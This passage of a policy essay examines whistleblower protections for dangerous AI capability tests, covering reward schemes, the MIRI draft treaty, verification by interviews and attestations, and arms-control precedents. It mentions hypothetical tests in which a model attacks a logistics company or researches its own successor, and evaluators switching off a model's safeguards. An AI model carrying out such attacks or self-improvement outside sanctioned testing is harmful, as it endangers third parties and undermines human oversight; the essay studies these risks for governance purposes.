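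Self-interest is a poor reason to ignore a report. At least ten of the 30 whistleblowers in the study had a grudge, and their reports still succeeded. Whatever the employee's motive, an investigator can check Test A against the victim's network logs and Test B against the lab's server records. A report of Test C depends much more on her judgment, so errors or exaggeration would be harder to detect. But because rewards come from fines, she would have no financial reason to exaggerate.

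Rewards that grow with the fine create a different problem, because an employee who notices a small breach could earn more by waiting for it to become a large one. With a dangerous model, that delay could be disastrous. The SEC reduces a related risk, that employees will skip internal channels to claim the reward sooner. If an employee reports to her company first and to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her as having reported to it on the earlier date. An AI office could copy this rule and pay less to anyone who delayed without a good reason.

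Advice is easier to defend because it can prevent bad reports as well as encourage good ones. An adviser could tell an engineer that evaluators routinely switch off a model's safeguards, or help her see that a server log contradicts the company's framework. Beri and Baker suggest that the office tell people whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. A court might later disagree, so Congress would have to decide whether employees who relied on the advice stay protected. The advisers should work separately from the investigators, because employees may otherwise be afraid to ask for help.

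For foreign whistleblowers, Beri and Baker propose S visas, which the United States gives to people who help with certain criminal and terrorism investigations. These visas are scarce and require a law-enforcement sponsor. They would poorly suit someone who reported Test B, since breaking a framework under SB 53 is a civil violation. A researcher already working at an American lab would benefit more from a rule that let her stay in the country during her retaliation case. Such a rule could attract weak claims from people who wanted more time, but an early check for reasonable cause would exclude many of them.

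Beri and Baker would introduce a generous reward programme gradually, because companies might otherwise cite it as a reason to resist audits. They also question whether auditors should receive full rewards for finding problems they are already paid to find. The same reasoning could apply to outside evaluators, but these evaluators would still need protection from retaliation.

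## How would reporting work under an international ban?

No treaty bans capability tests today. Several draft agreements would ban some AI research, and the most detailed would protect insiders who report banned research, including by offering them asylum. But a government hiding a banned project could treat the report as espionage, and none of the drafts fully solves that problem.

The closest thing to negotiations is between the United States and China. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The channel would carry warnings between governments, not reports from employees. Neither side has said publicly who would staff it or what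 would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

### Where a capability test would fall

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China, though they acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. The two countries would initially be the only members of the coalition's Executive Council.

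The draft bans training a model with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier developer, and further training an existing model with more than 10^23. It also allows the coalition to prohibit research that would materially advance superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, such as research on better methods for training general-purpose models.

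Most capability tests would remain legal, because they use a finished model without changing it. The coalition could also make exceptions for safety evaluations. Some agreements might require tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) gives the example of a rule that companies must measure how much a model increases access to weapons of mass destruction.

A test could still break the agreement in two ways. Evaluators sometimes retrain a model to bring out abilities that prompting misses, and a large enough retraining run would exceed the limit. A test could also produce banned research. In Test C, a model does the research needed to build its successor. If the model found a much better training method, the company would probably have done prohibited research, whatever it planned to do with the result.

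Test C breaks no rule now, but under a ban it would be the clearest violation of the three. Test A, the attack on a logistics company, would still be an ordinary crime but would not normally fall under the treaty. Test B, which exposes an unreleased model on the wrong servers, would fall under the treaty only if the company had trained the model illegally or the exposure created a risk of extinction.

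### What the draft promises whistleblowers

Article X of the MIRI draft protects anyone who in good faith gives the coalition or a member government credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. It also covers reports of other activities that pose "a serious risk of human extinction", but it would not cover reports to a newspaper. The protection applies to employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and public officials, and to relatives and close associates who help them or are in danger because of the report. It would therefore cover an outside evaluator, whom the proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act might not protect.

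Governments would have to prevent retaliation, including dismissal, blacklisting, lawsuits, prosecution, imprisonment and violence. Non-disclosure agreements would be void if they limited protected reports. The coalition and its members would run confidential channels that accept anonymous reports, and members would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. Punishing a whistleblower or revealing her identity would violate the agreement, and the Executive Council could respond with extra monitoring, sanctions or an order to give up AI hardware.

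An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), promised whistleblower protections and an international hotline. The MIRI draft is more specific, but it consists of promises between governments and does not give a researcher a right to sue, back pay or her old job. A researcher dismissed by a San Francisco lab could not rely on the promised protections unless Congress turned them into American law.

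The draft also has conflicting rules on secrecy. It requires the coalition's technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but also to pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. If a Chinese researcher reported a secret Chinese project, her own government could receive the report. The technical body would need clear authority to remove names and other identifying details before sharing reports, and perhaps to withhold a report from the accused government.

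The council also decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a finding that it had jailed a whistleblower. Either could also block a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. An online version, *Article X*, requires only a majority for these inspections, but this helps only if the council has more than two members. The introduction to the online draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, describes the text as illustrative and says its authors are not well-versed in international law.

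### Why a small test depends on insiders

A large training run is hard to hide because it needs a lot of hardware and electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with computing power equal to about 10,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. Finding one equal to fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Their draft would exempt clusters of 16 or fewer from monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

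A capability test can be even smaller, since running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. Much AI research can also be done on a small scale. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that developers used less computing power than eight H100s provide to make about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models. He calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable".

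The difficulty is that a small test also has few witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 94 percent. With only 12 witnesses, as in the earlier example of Test B, it falls to 11 percent:

- 1 − 0.99^287 = 0.94
- 1 − 0.99^12 = 0.11

The chance of at least one report would reach 50 percent only if each of the 12 people had about a 6 percent chance of reporting. The 1 percent figure is invented, and the real chance could be much lower because a government hiding a project would choose loyal people.

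Automation could further reduce the number of witnesses. A model that succeeded at Test C could replace some of the researchers who might have reported the next test. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A company could remove this training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation and might report it.

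### Interviews and signed statements

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban, from search warrants to automated reviews of code. For finding secret projects, he puts whistleblowers first, and he expects them and intelligence gathering to be the most effective methods. He suggests anonymous reporting channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards modelled on the SEC's. He also wants national leaders to declare that joining a secret project is a serious offence, even if a superior orders it.

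Interviews could reach people who would never volunteer a report. Inspectors would ask researchers with relevant skills whether they had done banned work since the agreement began. Scher suggests that the researcher's home country might oversee the interview to prevent inspector misconduct. But few people would accuse their own government in front of one of its officials. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) instead recommends neutral locations and safety guarantees.

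An interviewee can expose a violation without knowing about it. Suppose a company declares that a cluster ran only customer requests in March, and an engineer mentions that her team lost access to it for two weeks that month. Inspectors would have a discrepancy to investigate. For this reason, Baker and colleagues propose asking employees for facts that should match the company's declarations. They do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

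Signed attestations would be cheaper. Under Scher's proposal, a company would periodically submit statements in which at least five employees from different divisions attest that no banned research is under way or planned. He compares this to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify financial reports and punishes false statements. He concedes that attestations would not work against a highly competent adversary.

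If a company chose the signers, it could pick five people who knew nothing about a test and would sign honestly. Random selection would help only a little. If 12 of a lab's 1,000 employees knew about the test, five randomly chosen signers would have about a 6 percent chance of including any of them. Inspectors would do better to require signatures from the people who run evaluations and allocate computing power. Those people would risk punishment if they lied, and if any refused to sign, inspectors would know where to look.

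### Visits that everyone has to make

Ordinary encryption may not protect a researcher from her own government, which could film her screen or tamper with her computer. A private trip to an inspector's office would also expose her. Baker and colleagues propose that the company regularly send all relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors have secured. Every visit would last the same length of time, so a long meeting would not reveal who had reported something.

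The company and the inspectors would agree beforehand on what employees may discuss. An employee could describe a violation in general terms and identify what to investigate, but could not hand over models, data or code. She could also use a supervised computer to read the company's declarations about her own work, with the screen hidden from both sides' representatives, and then tell the inspectors whether the declarations were true.

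Baker and colleagues designed this for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they worry about the number of visits. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees. If each employee made a half-hour visit every three months, one company's visits would take 200,000 hours a year, enough work for more than 130 full-time interviewers at 1,500 hours each. AI labs are much smaller. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers in total. Seven interviewers could see all of them on the same schedule.

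A company could also leave people off the list or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the list with publications and social media, test whether visitors have the knowledge their jobs require, and check whether the team is a plausible size. An employee who attended could mention a missing colleague. These checks would work poorly for a researcher who had never published and whose colleagues all kept the secret.

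Equal visits hide who spoke to the inspectors, but the company could still narrow its list of suspects if the inspectors demanded one server's logs the next morning. The source would be safer if the inspectors asked for the logs during a routine inspection.

### What happened in arms control

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best evidence that insiders can reveal what outside monitoring misses. The 1972 treaty banning these weapons included no inspections, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret programme after joining. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them at a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. His account allowed the British and American governments to confront Soviet leaders, who let a joint team visit four sites in January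 1991.

At one site, a technician told the British inspector David Kelly that staff were working with smallpox, but managers then denied it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in detail.

But about 17 years passed between the signing of the treaty and Pasechnik's defection, despite the huge number of potential witnesses. Alibek later wrote that he had believed the Americans had a similar programme until he visited their sites in December 1991. The MIRI draft relies partly on insiders' own fear of superintelligence. If their government convinces them that a rival is cheating, they may fear falling behind more than they fear superintelligence. Inspections that visibly confirm the rival's compliance could therefore also encourage whistleblowers.

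The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Representatives of the inspected government attend and can object to questions they consider irrelevant. The interviews help inspectors check records but give a whistleblower no privacy. The convention also allows challenge inspections that a country cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no government has ever requested one. The convention's council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters vote, whereas the MIRI draft requires council consent before an inspection. If governments have been reluctant to use the convention's stronger power, a whistleblower cannot count on her report leading to an inspection under the MIRI draft.

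Inspectors in Iraq had broader rights. In November 2002 the UN Security Council authorised them to interview anyone in private and to take interviewees and their families abroad. By March 2003, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and only 10 had accepted on its terms. Iraq turned out not to have the stockpiles inspectors were looking for, so the refusals were poor evidence of guilt. Compulsory visits for everyone would avoid this problem, because no scientist would have to explain to the government why she had agreed to go.

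### When a government calls the report espionage

Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs and details of its weapons work to the *Sunday Times* in 1986. An Israeli agent lured him from London to Rome, where other agents drugged him and took him to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel barred him from leaving the country after his release in 2004. Norway rejected his asylum request that year, partly because officials thought helping him leave would look hostile to Israel.

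The MIRI draft would probably not have protected someone in Vanunu's position. Vanunu went to a newspaper, and Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its nuclear programme did not violate the treaty. An AI researcher would be in a stronger position if her country had joined the ban and she reported to the coalition. However, Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear treaty and its inspection system do not protect informants from their own governments.

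Asylum helps a researcher only if she can leave her country and another will take her. The 1951 Refugee Convention requires a "well-founded fear of being persecuted" for reasons such as political opinion, and a government could argue that it was merely prosecuting her for revealing secrets. Scher and colleagues accept that the convention may need an amendment or a supplementary agreement to cover AI whistleblowers.

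Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents for offering asylum to AI researchers. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 people a year, plus their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Both laws served American interests, so a rival might see asylum for AI researchers as recruitment. Rewards would increase this suspicion, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that rewards could look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

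The draft would forbid members to prosecute someone for a protected report, but a judge might still apply the country's secrecy laws unless the legislature changed them. The government could also charge the researcher with something unrelated, such as tax evasion, and deny any connection to the report.

The agreed questions in Baker and colleagues' proposal offer a partial answer. A government that has accepted a list of questions has consented to its researchers answering them, so it could exempt those answers from its espionage law in advance. The exemption would not cover a researcher who smuggled out a model's weights. If the government imprisoned a researcher for answering a permitted question, she would be absent from the inspectors' next scheduled visit, and they could demand to see her. This would make an arrest harder to hide, though it would not stop a government that was ready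 to abandon the treaty.

### Objections to banning and monitoring research

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue that a limit on computing power would soon fail without such restrictions, because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, an ability that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take less than 10^22, and training runs that small would need no approval under the draft.

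This is a strong argument for restricting research if one already accepts a long halt, but it does not show that the halt is worth the lost medicines, scientific progress and income. That depends on how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe and whether safety research could solve the problem sooner, and experts disagree widely about both.

It would also be hard to define the banned research. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledges that benign AI activities are hard to tell from dangerous ones. The draft permits work on medical diagnosis, for instance, but a team doing that work might discover a better way to train any model. A colleague could then report them in good faith and be wrong. Researchers could ask the coalition for a ruling beforehand, but its director could change the boundary with immediate effect for up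 to 30 days. Safety evaluators might avoid useful tests such as Test C for fear of crossing it.

The monitoring could do more lasting harm. The draft would let the coalition interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher's list goes further and includes sting operations, monitoring software on work computers and bans on personal devices at work. He warns that governments could misuse some of these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Governments could also use records from the monitoring to find whistleblowers.

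Scher and colleagues reply that building superintelligence without a treaty carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because a handful of people might control it. This reply depends on the ban working. If a secret project succeeded anyway, the world would have both the surveillance and the superintelligence. Whistleblower channels carry much less risk of authoritarianism, since they don't require constant surveillance of researchers. A government could also introduce them before agreeing to the rest of the treaty.
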